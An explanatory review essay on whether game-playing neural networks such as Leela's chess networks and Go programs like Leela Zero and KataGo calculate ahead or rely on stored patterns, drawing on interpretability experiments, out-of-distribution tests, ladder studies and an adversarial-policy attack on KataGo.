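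Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. Cruz excluded mates because T82 seems to behave differently when one is near. The first moves of both lines also had to remain legal on the altered board, but T82 had to rate both much lower there. A change that spoiled only one line would have made the two hard to compare.

The lines are equal only in T82's estimate. A Lichess puzzle normally has a single winning move, so T82 rates a right move and a wrong one equally. If it does compare lines, the comparison has not produced a clear preference in these positions.

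Patching the square where B lands consistently raised the odds of A, and patching A's square raised the odds of B. This was expected, because the policy head computes each move's score partly from the square where it lands. More interestingly, patching the square where line B's third move lands often raised the odds of A, and the same held with the lines swapped. These effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz attributes this largely to T82 splitting its probability between the lines, and notes that the split was clearly uneven in about half to two thirds of the puzzles. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups reported.

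Cruz takes the shift from one line to the other as what we would expect from look-ahead. But the policy head's softmax would produce the same shift without any comparison inside the network. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45%, and all other moves share 10%. Damage to B's third move lowers B's raw score by 1, which multiplies its weight by e^−1, or about 0.368. All the other raw scores stay the same:

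- weight of B: 0.45 × 0.368 = 0.166
- total weight: 0.45 + 0.166 + 0.10 = 0.716
- new probability of A: 0.45 / 0.716 = 63%

The log odds of A rise by 0.73, although A's raw score has not changed.

The result shows that T82 uses information about how the second line continues. This is evidence against the idea that T82 examines one favoured line and otherwise falls back on a move that looks safe. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the effects are averages over many puzzles. If T82 followed only line A in half of them and only line B in the rest, the third moves of both lines would still matter on average. To rule this out, researchers would need to find both effects in the same position.

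The head L12H12 often carries information from a line's third move to its first. Cruz found that it does this within line A and within line B, with no significant links between them. If T82 compares the two lines, it does so outside this head.

The hand-composed positions with two different mates are an exception, because there L12H12 also attended from the third-move square of each mate to the first-move square of the other. Cruz suggests this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. A simpler possibility is that the head responds to any square where a mate might land, regardless of which first move prepares it. Attention weights alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

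### Blocking one win or both

Jenner described a more direct test to Filan. The team set up a few positions with two first moves that each begin a mating sequence. T82's forecast of a win stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to taking a maximum, since either mate is enough to win.

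Minimax predicts this pattern, which does not depend on moves competing for probability because the forecast comes from the value head. But the team tried the experiment only briefly and never published it, partly because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

The scale of measurement also matters. Suppose T82 recognises each mate separately, and each adds 4 to the log odds of winning, from a starting point of −1:

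| Mates T82 recognises | Log odds of winning | Forecast of a win |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 99.9% |
| One | 3 | 95% |
| Neither | −1 | 27% |

Blocking one mate lowers the forecast by about 5 percentage points, and blocking both lowers it by 73. If the team measured probabilities, two independent patterns whose effects add in log odds would therefore look like a logical "or". Measured in log odds, the same network's forecast would fall by 4 for one mate and 8 for both, which is just the sum of the separate effects. Jenner did not say which scale the team used.

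Cruz examined a related case, using ten puzzles in which the first two moves are fixed and the player then has a choice of two mates. In the puzzle with the strongest effects, both mates added support for the first move through head L12H12, though its contribution was fairly small. Under minimax, a second mate adds nothing to a move that already wins by force, so adding support from both mates looks more like voting. But one head in one puzzle is very little evidence, and a later layer could still take the maximum.

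### Separate pathways for different moves

Lin and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They started with two candidate moves in the larger Leela network, BT4, and asked which internal features each move depends on. They call the features behind a move, together with the links between them, its reasoning pathway. They build it as follows:

1. They remove one active feature's contribution, let the remaining layers run, and record how much the move's probability changes.
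2. They repeat this for the other active features and keep those with the largest effects. In their detailed example, they kept 200.
3. They remove each of these features again and measure how much the later ones change.
4. They draw a link wherever a later feature changes by more than 10%.

To compare the network's two most likely moves, the team kept the 100 most influential features for each and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the total number of different features. If the sets share 13 features, for example, they contain 187 different ones, so the overlap is 13/187, or about 7%.

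| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features, out of 100 per move |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | About 13 |
| Confident: the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | About 3 |
| Confused: the top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | About 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | About 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The team also measured how strongly the features affect one another. Path cohesion is the average change in a pathway's later features when one of its earlier features is removed. Path coupling measures the same effect between the pathways of two different moves. In positions where BT4 was confident, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

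Much of this separation follows from the design of the network. In the later layers, the influential features are concentrated on a move's source and target squares, the only squares the policy head uses for that move. The influential features for two moves with no squares in common must therefore end up on different squares. The team's notation also treats the same feature on two squares as two items. If the overlap measure does the same, a general rook detector that supports one move when active on h4 and another when active on e1 would not count as shared.

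Confident positions are also poorly suited to testing whether BT4 compares alternative lines. If the top move leads by at least 80 points, the second has a probability of at most 10%, so the choice is not close. The overlap is about five times as high in confused positions, where comparison would matter most. This could mean that close candidates share some evaluation, or only that similar moves depend on the same facts about the board.

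### Evaluations or votes

Low coupling does not rule out search. A network could follow each line separately, evaluate the final position, and use the result as the move's raw score. The softmax would then give the highest probability to the move with the best result, so the last step of the search, comparing the lines, would happen in the output layer. Independent pattern detectors could also produce low coupling if each raised the score of its own move when its conditions held and the softmax turned the scores into probabilities.

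In a search, each line's score depends on the value of the position at its end, and all lines are scored on a common scale, whereas in a vote, a move's score reflects how strongly the current board resembles positions where that move was good. Overlap, cohesion and coupling do not measure this difference.

One of the team's own examples fits voting better. In the position where White can mate at once on h7, BT4 gave the mating move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture with check and 26.1% for another queen move. A search that tried all three moves and recognised checkmate would strongly favour the mate. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one, but they show that it does not reliably check even the first move of each line.

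Lin and colleagues then removed the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate:

| Move | Raw score before | Raw score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.28% |

The raw scores moved in opposite directions, so the softmax cannot explain the whole change. The pathways are evidently not independent, and one fact about the board can favour one candidate and count against the others. The team's explanation is that the pawn leads BT4 to represent its queen as protected and its defence as stable, which favours cautious moves. This fits the rise of the mating move but not the collapse of the other queen move. Whatever the mechanism, a pawn that is irrelevant to a forced mate should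 not affect the result of a search that has found the mate.

### The missing opponent

Minimax chooses moves for the opponent as well as the player, yet patching the squares of the opponent's moves, where they differ from the player's, had no significant direct effect in any of Cruz's puzzle sets. Probes can still decode the opponent's moves. In the set where all five moves land on different squares, their accuracy is high, and generally highest after layer 13. Some of that accuracy comes from regularities of the board, because probes on an untrained network also did notably well on the first two moves.

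Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that the reply is usually obvious. With only one plausible reply, taking the minimum changes nothing, so T82 could solve these puzzles whether or not it can compare several replies. The missing effect would then be little evidence about whether T82 uses minimax.

Their other explanation is that a player's move does not get worse when the opponent's best reply disappears. In the example at the start of this section, X is worth 0.2 because of Black's second reply. If an experimenter erases that reply, X appears to be worth 0.9, so a minimax search would make X more likely. The patching experiments mainly test for moves that become less likely. This explanation does not apply to a search that plays out the line one board at a time, which would miss the g6 mate if it lost the pawn's capture.

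Patching misses indirect effects, as Cruz notes, and it may also miss an effect because of how the boards were altered. Many of the altered boards spoil the line after the opponent's reply, so the opponent would reply the same way on both boards. Copying the reply's square from one board to the other would then change little, even if T82 used it. One head in T82 also seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves. Jenner mentioned it in the LessWrong post, but the team never studied it systematically.

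BT4 represents the opponent mostly through threats and defended squares. Lin and colleagues traced one choice to a feature for a mating threat by the enemy queen, and another to a knight's ability to defend h7 against mate. Facts like these can replace working out the opponent's reply. For example, if an enemy rook guards a square, a queen that lands there will be lost. These facts are less reliable when the player's own move changes what the enemy pieces can do, as the knight sacrifice does by drawing the pawn away from h7. A search would account for the change by examining the new board, while a recalled pattern would have to include it already.

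A better test would use positions where the opponent's reply decides whether a tactic works. In the version of the g6 puzzle with a black bishop on d2, an experimenter could copy the values for h6, the blocking square, from a board without the bishop. If this made the knight move more likely, T82 would have been using Black's defence to reject it. A stored exception for that bishop would have the same effect, so the test would also need a defence that was absent from T82's training data.

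## Testing on positions unlike the training games

A general look-ahead procedure should carry over to unfamiliar positions better than stored patterns do, because its steps work wherever the rules of chess hold. Testing this requires positions that are unfamiliar as well as new, since nearly every chess game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on positions from 10 million Lichess games. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had occurred in its training data. The network can't have solved most of them by recalling whole positions, but it could still have recalled patterns such as the g6 sacrifice, which involve only part of the board and recur in many new positions.

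Even a small network can do well on new puzzles of a familiar kind. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a language model with 25 million parameters on 13.3 million puzzle positions, each paired with its best move. The model solved 71.9% of 300 mates in one, two or three that it had not trained on. Tang attributes scores like this to pattern-matching but did not examine the network's internal values. The network might therefore calculate, but its score is a reason not to treat success on ordinary puzzles as evidence of search.

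Weaker play on strange boards is not decisive either. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested the full Leela engine, with two seconds of search per position, on well-known opening positions, positions reached by random moves, and boards with pieces scattered at random. The engine's average loss per move ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), depending on the type of position. Since this engine searches, a network could also search and still play much worse in some kinds of position than in others.

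### Composed chess problems

The LessWrong user p.b. looked for a more specific sign of calculation in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In an earlier thought experiment, p.b. had imagined a network that both chooses moves and predicts whether there is a forced mate. Leela's network is similar because it chooses moves and has a value head that forecasts the result of the game. If the network picks the first move of a mating line because it has calculated the mate, it should also forecast a win.

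The test used composed problems, which people design as puzzles rather than take from games. They look different from Leela's training positions, and composers try to make the first move hard to guess. p.b. downloaded 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 in which White moves first and wins.

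In many of these problems White is far ahead, and the hard part is finding the fastest mate. Leela did not train for that, because a slow win counts as much as a quick one. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves.

Leela's network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Random guessing among about 30 legal moves would succeed about 3% of the time. Much of what the network learned from games therefore carries over to these problems. However, p.b. checked only the first move, not whether the network would have played the rest of the solution.

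People and search programs usually find longer mates harder. Leela's network solved the deeper mates more often than the shallow ones, which p.b. took as a sign of pattern recognition. p.b. attributes the result to short problems having more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put something beautiful. If so, the result may depend more on how people compose problems than on how the network solves them. On ordinary puzzles, however, the larger Leela network BT4 solves mates in one more often than mates in five.

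### Why a calculated mate should bring certainty

The forecasts are better evidence than the depth result. If a network has followed a line to checkmate and found no defence, it can forecast a certain win for White even when White is a queen and a rook behind, because checkmate ends the game. Picking the same move because similar moves often work would not justify such a confident forecast.

The win probability forecast by Leela's network averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. A human solver becomes much more confident on finding the mate, but p.b. saw no such jump in the network. Even the small difference might be due to other differences between the solved and unsolved problems.

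The forecast also depended heavily on material. In problems where the network chose the right first move, its average forecast dropped to zero when White was too far behind in material, although someone who had calculated the mate would ignore the missing pieces.

A simple calculation shows how little successful calculation these averages suggest. Suppose the average forecast is 95% when the network has calculated the mate and 30% when it has guessed the move. If s is the share of solved mates that it calculated, an overall average of 40% requires:

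0.95 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.40, so s = 0.10 / 0.65 = 15%

On these assumptions, the network calculated about one in seven of the mates it solved.

The assumption of 95% may be too high, however. Sandmann and colleagues compared T82's forecast for a position with its forecasts for the positions one move later, weighted by the probability the policy head gives each move. On average, the two roughly agree. The value head therefore seems to allow for the chance that the policy will play something else. Suppose the policy gives the mating move 40%, the forecast after that move is 95%, and the average forecast after the other moves is 5%:

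0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.41

A forecast of about 40% is therefore possible even when the network fully recognises that the right move wins. p.b.'s argument still holds in a weaker form, because a search that had found a forced mate should not leave 60% of the probability on moves that don't win. The averaging can't easily explain forecasts near zero. If the policy gave a recognised mate even 30%, the forecast should be close to 30% or higher. So when White was far behind, probably either the network had not recognised the mate or the information had not reached the value head.

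### Whether the problems were too hard

Jenner replied that the problems are probably so hard that Leela often can't work out the tactic. The right first move may look natural, so the network can choose it without finding why it wins. In that case there is no reason to expect a confident forecast, and the result would not show what happens when the network does find a tactic.

From this explanation, Jenner predicted that the patching effects would be smaller on p.b.'s problems than on the Lichess puzzles. Jenner also expected Leela to give less probability to the correct first moves, and often to choose wrong moves later in the line even after starting correctly. The weak network Little Demon 2 was expected to give those first moves a fair amount of probability. Jenner offered to test these predictions if p.b. shared the problems, but neither seems to have published such a test.

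Jenner's team had used a weak network, Little Demon 2, to remove puzzles with a guessable first move. p.b. had considered doing the same, but expected critics to object that the filter would select problems that neural networks are bad at, so a larger network would be likely to fail them too. This is a reasonable objection to a low success rate on filtered problems, but it matters less for the forecasts, where the comparison is between problems Leela solves and problems it misses. p.b. could have grouped the problems by how much probability Little Demon 2 gave the right move. If solving a problem sharply raised Leela's forecast only when that probability was low, that would support Jenner.

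Sandmann and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison on Lichess puzzles that passed Jenner's filters. On the 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves, its average forecast is a 63% chance of a win, 21.6% of a draw and 15.4% of a loss. Its average forecast of a win is 21.6% on the 8,648 puzzles they selected because an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final output does not. The difference is about 41 percentage points, compared with about 10 in p.b.'s experiment.

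This supports Jenner's view that T82's moves and forecasts can be closely related when the puzzles suit the network. But the filters kept only solved puzzles in which T82 was confident of the player's moves. Confidence in a winning move raises the forecast whether the network calculated the win or recognised a familiar pattern. The average of 63% is also well short of certainty, although in some of these puzzles the player wins only material.

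Jenner's reply does not explain why the composed problems are so hard for Leela. A mate in two takes only three turns, and Cruz found effects from the fifth move in T82 and weak ones from the seventh. A general procedure that looks that far ahead should do better on short mates, yet p.b. found forecasts of about 40% for short and long mates alike. But a composed problem often begins with a quiet move, after which Black might have 20 legal replies and White needs an answer to each. A search that can follow only a few lines would fail there even if it were general. Jenner's puzzles mostly have one obvious reply, so p.b.'s problems have more lines to follow as well as being less familiar.

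The experiment is strong evidence that Leela's network cannot reliably calculate a forced mate in every position. It also makes calculation an unlikely explanation for most of the correct first moves in these problems. p.b. accepted that the network might still combine pattern recognition with a look-ahead algorithm that occasionally helps, but thought that ruling this out would require control over the training data or much better tools for examining networks.

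### A network trained without certain piece combinations

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to imitate Stockfish's choice of move in about 525 million positions from the dataset by Ruoss and colleagues. Nothing forces this network to play legal moves, so any illegal moves it makes help show how well it has learned the rules.

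Before training, the team removed about 2.5 million positions with piece combinations that can arise only when a pawn promotes. Some had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. Others had two bishops of the same player on squares of the same colour. The team then tested the network on these combinations and on other unusual boards:

| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top move | Puzzles solved in full |
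|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with excluded combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | |

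The share of puzzles solved in full fell by only 4.1 percentage points on the excluded combinations. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.3 points, so there may be no real drop. The puzzles with excluded combinations also had slightly shorter solutions, averaging 3.36 moves instead of 3.69, which may have made them easier.

This is good evidence that the network does not depend on having seen the exact set of pieces. It is weaker evidence for search, because a stored tactic could still work after the same change. A third queen moves like the other two, and if it plays no part in the tactic, the rest of the board may match a pattern from training. The team removed certain sets of pieces from the training data, while p.b.'s argument concerns a tactic or a defence that the network has never seen. Since Ruoss and colleagues made their dataset public,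 other researchers could remove one defensive idea from it in the same way.

In game positions with extra pieces, the network agreed with Stockfish about half as often as in ordinary ones. A puzzle has one clearly best move, but a player with three queens may have several moves that win easily, and choosing a different one from Stockfish counts as a disagreement. The network may therefore have played better than the drop in agreement suggests.

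The boards crowded with knights were the most extreme test. Each had the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights, with White to move. The network found Stockfish's top move in 2% of them, and one of Stockfish's top ten in 13.8%. Many other moves may also have won, so the 2% probably understates how well the network played. But there is no sign of a procedure that can find the best move however strange the board is.

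### Knowing the rules and finding a plan

The network's ability to play legal moves carried over much better than its ability to find strong ones. Even on the crowded boards, nine out of ten moves were legal. A legal move has to follow the rules for how that piece moves and must not expose the player's own king. Movement features like those Lin and colleagues found in BT4 could determine much of this without any look-ahead along a line.

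The network made four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles, all by moving a pinned piece, and 342 of the positions contained one. In one case, it moved Black's queen to a square where it would have given checkmate, but the queen was shielding its own king. The network apparently gave more weight to a familiar mating move than to the pin. That would fit recall, though it is only one example.

The 2026 conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, emphasizes this difference more. Its abstract describes the network's rule-based reasoning as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited".

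### Full games in Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the aim is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and wins by checkmate, while Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network played against the five weakest levels of Stockfish in Chess960 and of Fairy-Stockfish in Horde, which standard Stockfish cannot play.

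| Game | Place among six players | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% |
| Horde | 6th | 15% |

The network fell from third in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. The Stockfish levels search the same way in both, so the fall suggests that the network depends more on familiar positions than they do. Poor first moves by the network do not explain the fall, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game before the network took over.

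When the team asked the network for an opening move, it relied heavily on habitual moves. It advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of 959 shuffled starting positions (72%). Stockfish chose one of those two moves in 28% of the positions and varied its choices more with the placement of the pieces.

On Lichess, however, the network was rated slightly higher in Chess960 (1571) than in fast games of standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so Chess960 weakens both sides. The two ratings are hard to compare, though, because 57% of the Chess960 games were against people, compared with 14% of the standard games, and the Chess960 opponents were rated much higher on average.

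Horde is the closest of these tests to a change of goal, because Black no longer tries to give checkmate. The paper reports that the network won 76 of its 250 games as Black, but its results table implies 45, since the five opponents won 205 of those games as White and none were drawn. The network also won 31 games as White, so 76 is its total for both colours, which matches its 15% share of the points.

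Winning 45 of 250 games with an unfamiliar aim requires some useful knowledge. That knowledge could be a habit that also works in ordinary chess, such as capturing undefended pieces, rather than a plan for the new game. A general search given the new rules could pursue the new aim, but this network received only the board, which did not indicate that the aim had changed. Its failure at Horde therefore does not show that it would fail after some training on the new goal.

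The network is also much weaker than T82. It solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles in full, while Ruoss and colleagues measured 88.6% for Leela's policy network on a different set of Lichess puzzles. In bullet games on Lichess, T82's rating was about 750 points higher. The training targets also differed. This network was trained to predict only Stockfish's best move, while Leela was trained to predict how a search divided its visits among all the moves. The results therefore show how one chess transformer generalises, and T82 might do better in Chess960. According to Pleiss and colleagues, only one earlier study, by Mészáros and colleagues, used chess to separate generalisation from memorisation in transformers.

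### The proposal to retrain on helpmates

Unlike the Horde test, p.b.'s helpmate proposal would give Leela a chance to learn the new goal. In a helpmate, both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Black usually moves first, so a helpmate in two takes four turns. Sacrifices and checks that force the opponent's reply lose most of their purpose, because the opponent is already helping.

To solve helpmates, a searching network could keep most of its procedure. It would still generate lines and check whether they end in mate, but on Black's turns it would choose the move that helps White instead of the one that resists. A network that relies on stored tactics would have to learn many new patterns. An experimenter could train Leela further on a limited set of helpmates (fine-tuning) and measure how quickly it improves on new ones.

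Whether Leela searches or recalls tactics, it should learn faster than a network trained from scratch, because it can reuse components such as those that detect which squares a piece covers. Even p.b. thought the result would probably be hard to interpret.

A better comparison for Leela would be a network trained only to list legal moves and recognise checkmate. That training would teach the rules but do little to encourage look-ahead. Experimenters could also fine-tune both networks on helpmates in two and test them on helpmates in three. Stored tactics would be a difficult explanation to defend if Leela did much better on the longer problems and the heads that link later moves to earlier ones in ordinary puzzles did the same in helpmates. Leela's training on many mating positions would still give it some advantage, so the internal measurements would matter as much as the scores.

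Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes further training of a strong Leela-type network, but the goal is still to play ordinary chess well. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti tested the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same positions under ordinary rules and under atomic rules, in which every capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. The average loss in winning chances was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under the atomic rules. More reasoning reduced the losses under atomic rules but did not close the gap. These models can write out intermediate steps before they choose a move, so the results do not show what a policy network could learn to do in a single forward pass.

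## Ladders and encircled groups in Go

In chess, long lines are usually also complicated, so a network that fails on them may not look far enough ahead or may misjudge the positions in them. These causes are easier to separate in Go because the ladder, one of its most common tactics, runs for dozens of moves in which neither side has any real choice.

### Capture, eyes and the ladder

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) explains that the stones in a group share their liberties and that the opponent captures them together. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture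 it on the next move.

An eye is an empty point or small area that a group surrounds. A group with two separate one-point eyes is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties.

In terms of liberties, a ladder works like this:

1. The attacker leaves a defending stone with one liberty.
2. The defender extends to that point, which gives the group two liberties.
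3. The attacker fills one of them, so the group is in atari again.
4. The same situation recurs a little further along a diagonal staircase.

If the staircase reaches the edge of the board, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole chain. If the staircase reaches one of the defender's stones first, the chain gains liberties and escapes, leaving the attacker with many weak stones on both sides of it. Players call that stone a ladder breaker.

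*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the ladder as a pattern with virtually no branches. A ladder advances one point diagonally for every two moves by each side, so one that covers 15 points takes about 60 moves. By comparison, Cruz found only weak effects from the seventh move in T82. The outcome of a simple ladder is certain, and an experimenter can reverse it by placing one stone on the far side of the board, without changing anything near the first move.

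Beginners learn ladders early, but Go programs have long played them badly. KataGo avoids the problem with a hand-written ladder routine, which Leela Zero lacks. In rare positions, however, a player should chase a ladder that will fail, because the chase places useful stones on the other side of the board. A program that is given the ladder's outcome spends less search on such a chase and can miss its benefit.

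### One channel in Leela Zero

In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Leela Zero's 40-block network on 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair showed the start of the same ladder, with Black attacking and next to move, but one also had a breaker in the ladder's path. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

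Leela Zero holds 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the points. To find where the network records the breaker, the team copied channels from a run on the board with a breaker into a run on the board without one. They scored each copy from 0% (no change) to 100% (the full drop between the two boards).

Copying channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the drop. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. In terms of probability, the effect of channel 118 is:

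−0.925 − 0.799 × (3.375 − 0.925) = −2.88, and e^−2.88 = 5.6%

The probability of the ladder move therefore falls from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although there is no ladder breaker on the board. The intervention replaces 1,805 (5 × 361) of the 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce.

The network also computes whether the ladder works almost as soon as information about the breaker can reach the ladder move. In the team's example, the two are about eight points apart, so at two points per block the information needs at least four blocks to arrive. By the fifth block, channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards.

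A ladder that runs eight points diagonally takes about 32 moves. Four blocks make only eight updates, and steps that depend on one another need separate updates. The network therefore can't be working through the ladder one move per update. It would have to cover about four moves in each update, enough to extend the ladder by one diagonal point.

Ladders can run in four diagonal directions. A person who has learned one can read the others by turning the board, but a convolutional network's architecture doesn't make it treat rotated positions the same way. Leela Zero handles all four directions about equally well, using a separate mechanism for each. The Redwood team studied one direction in detail, and further work suggested that the other three each have a similar early channel.

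### Reading, shortcut or stored pattern

When the team moved one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. The channel therefore seems to record that a stone lies along a certain diagonal, whether or not a ladder would reach it. Later blocks must combine this with other information about whether a ladder is starting.

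Go players use a similar shortcut. In the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, MikeKyle asked how self-taught Go programs cope with ladders. Another player, moha, replied that a network could compare the nearest stones on neighbouring diagonals. If the first stone in the path belongs to the defender, the ladder fails. Others mentioned the "rule of six", by which players check a band of diagonals six points wide instead of imagining every move.

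A convolutional network could apply this rule by passing the colour of the first stone on the diagonal back along it, one point per update. The rule would work at any distance the network's blocks can span, so it would be more general than a store of separate ladders. But it would give the result of a 32-move line without representing that line, generating moves or evaluating the positions they lead to.

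This explanation fits the early verdict and the finding that the channel's values do not depend on whether there is a ladder. But the team did not establish how the channel computes these values. They found 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to them, but together these reproduced only 31.5% of the full drop, or about 40% of the channel's own effect. A set of stored detectors, one for each common distance, could also produce an early verdict.

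Part of the process seems to depend on familiar shapes. The team used only two starting lengths for the ladders, because the network judged them much less accurately when fewer or more steps were already on the board. They suspect this is because players rarely play ladders out, so long ones are scarce in the training games. If the network read ladders step by step, half-finished ones should be easier to judge, because fewer steps would remain.

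### Players' tests of longer ladders

Go players have tried longer ladders informally. xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, gave seven Leela Zero networks a position where White could start a ladder across most of the board, and a second one where the same ladder was broken. The table shows the probability that each network gave White's ladder move before any search:

| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder is broken |
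|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

The nearest breaking stone is about 12 points from the ladder move, so information about it needs about six blocks to reach that move. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks had enough blocks for this, yet their probabilities hardly depended on whether the ladder worked. Training must also teach a network to carry the information that far and use it. The 40-block network also came later in the project, so the test can't separate the effect of depth from that of longer training.

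The test also covers only one arrangement. The stones in the other three corners all change colour between the two positions, so the 40-block network might have learned only that ladders towards a black corner fail. Another player, Uberdude, suggested moving the breaking stones one point at a time to see whether the network's output changed when they no longer broke the ladder. That would be a much better test of whether it had learned a general rule.

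In the same discussion, the player ez4u found a ladder that a later network, 266, got wrong. White had started a working ladder, and Black replied with a distant stone that broke it. The network preferred a nearby answer for White that left the ladder broken. A search of 1.3 million steps tried Black's escape only three times after that answer, because the search rarely tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. The low probability for the escape was right before Black's reply and had apparently persisted after it.

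The architecture also seems to matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two 10-block networks trained on a million human games. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks, which can link distant points directly. They trained a probe on each network to predict whether the defender escapes, using 1.66 million ladders from real games. On separate test ladders, the convolutional network's probe was right 59% of the time and the mixed network's 80%.

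Half the ladders in the collection succeeded, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%. The test also counted uncertain predictions as wrong, which may have lowered both scores. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty is in combining information from distant points on the board. Direct links between points would be less obviously helpful if the main difficulty were working through a long sequence of moves.

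### Large groups and closed loops

Counting liberties requires no look-ahead, because they are all on the current board. Yet players have found positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or will be after the next move. Wang and colleagues report similar failures in other programs and note that an intermediate player would easily judge these positions correctly. KataGo receives liberty counts from another hand-written routine, which reduces the problem.

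Wang and colleagues found a more serious weakness by training a second network, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. With about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to build a small group, lure KataGo into surrounding that group with a large closed loop of stones, and then surround and capture the loop.

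The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is already stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it is not a strong player in general. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before its loop was captured.

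Other programs share the weakness. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat Leela Zero without a computer's help, even though the program searched 100,000 steps per move.

### Counting round a circle

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation based on how convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points. At each stone, the network could take the liberty count from the stone on one side, add any new liberties next to the current stone, and pass the total to the stone on the other side. This can give the correct total in a group that branches but never rejoins itself, because every count reaches an end of the group.

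In a closed loop, the messages never reach an end. Suppose a loop has 20 stones and 3 liberties, and each update passes a message to the next stone. After 20 updates, the message has gone round once and the liberty count is 3. The count reaches 6 after 40 updates and 12 after 80, so the group looks safe even though three moves could capture it.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Wu compares the failure to do this with a common programming mistake, exploring a graph without recording which nodes have been visited. The faulty rule needs less memory and works in nearly every game. Wu estimates that vulnerable large loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to correct the rule. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and cause no trouble.

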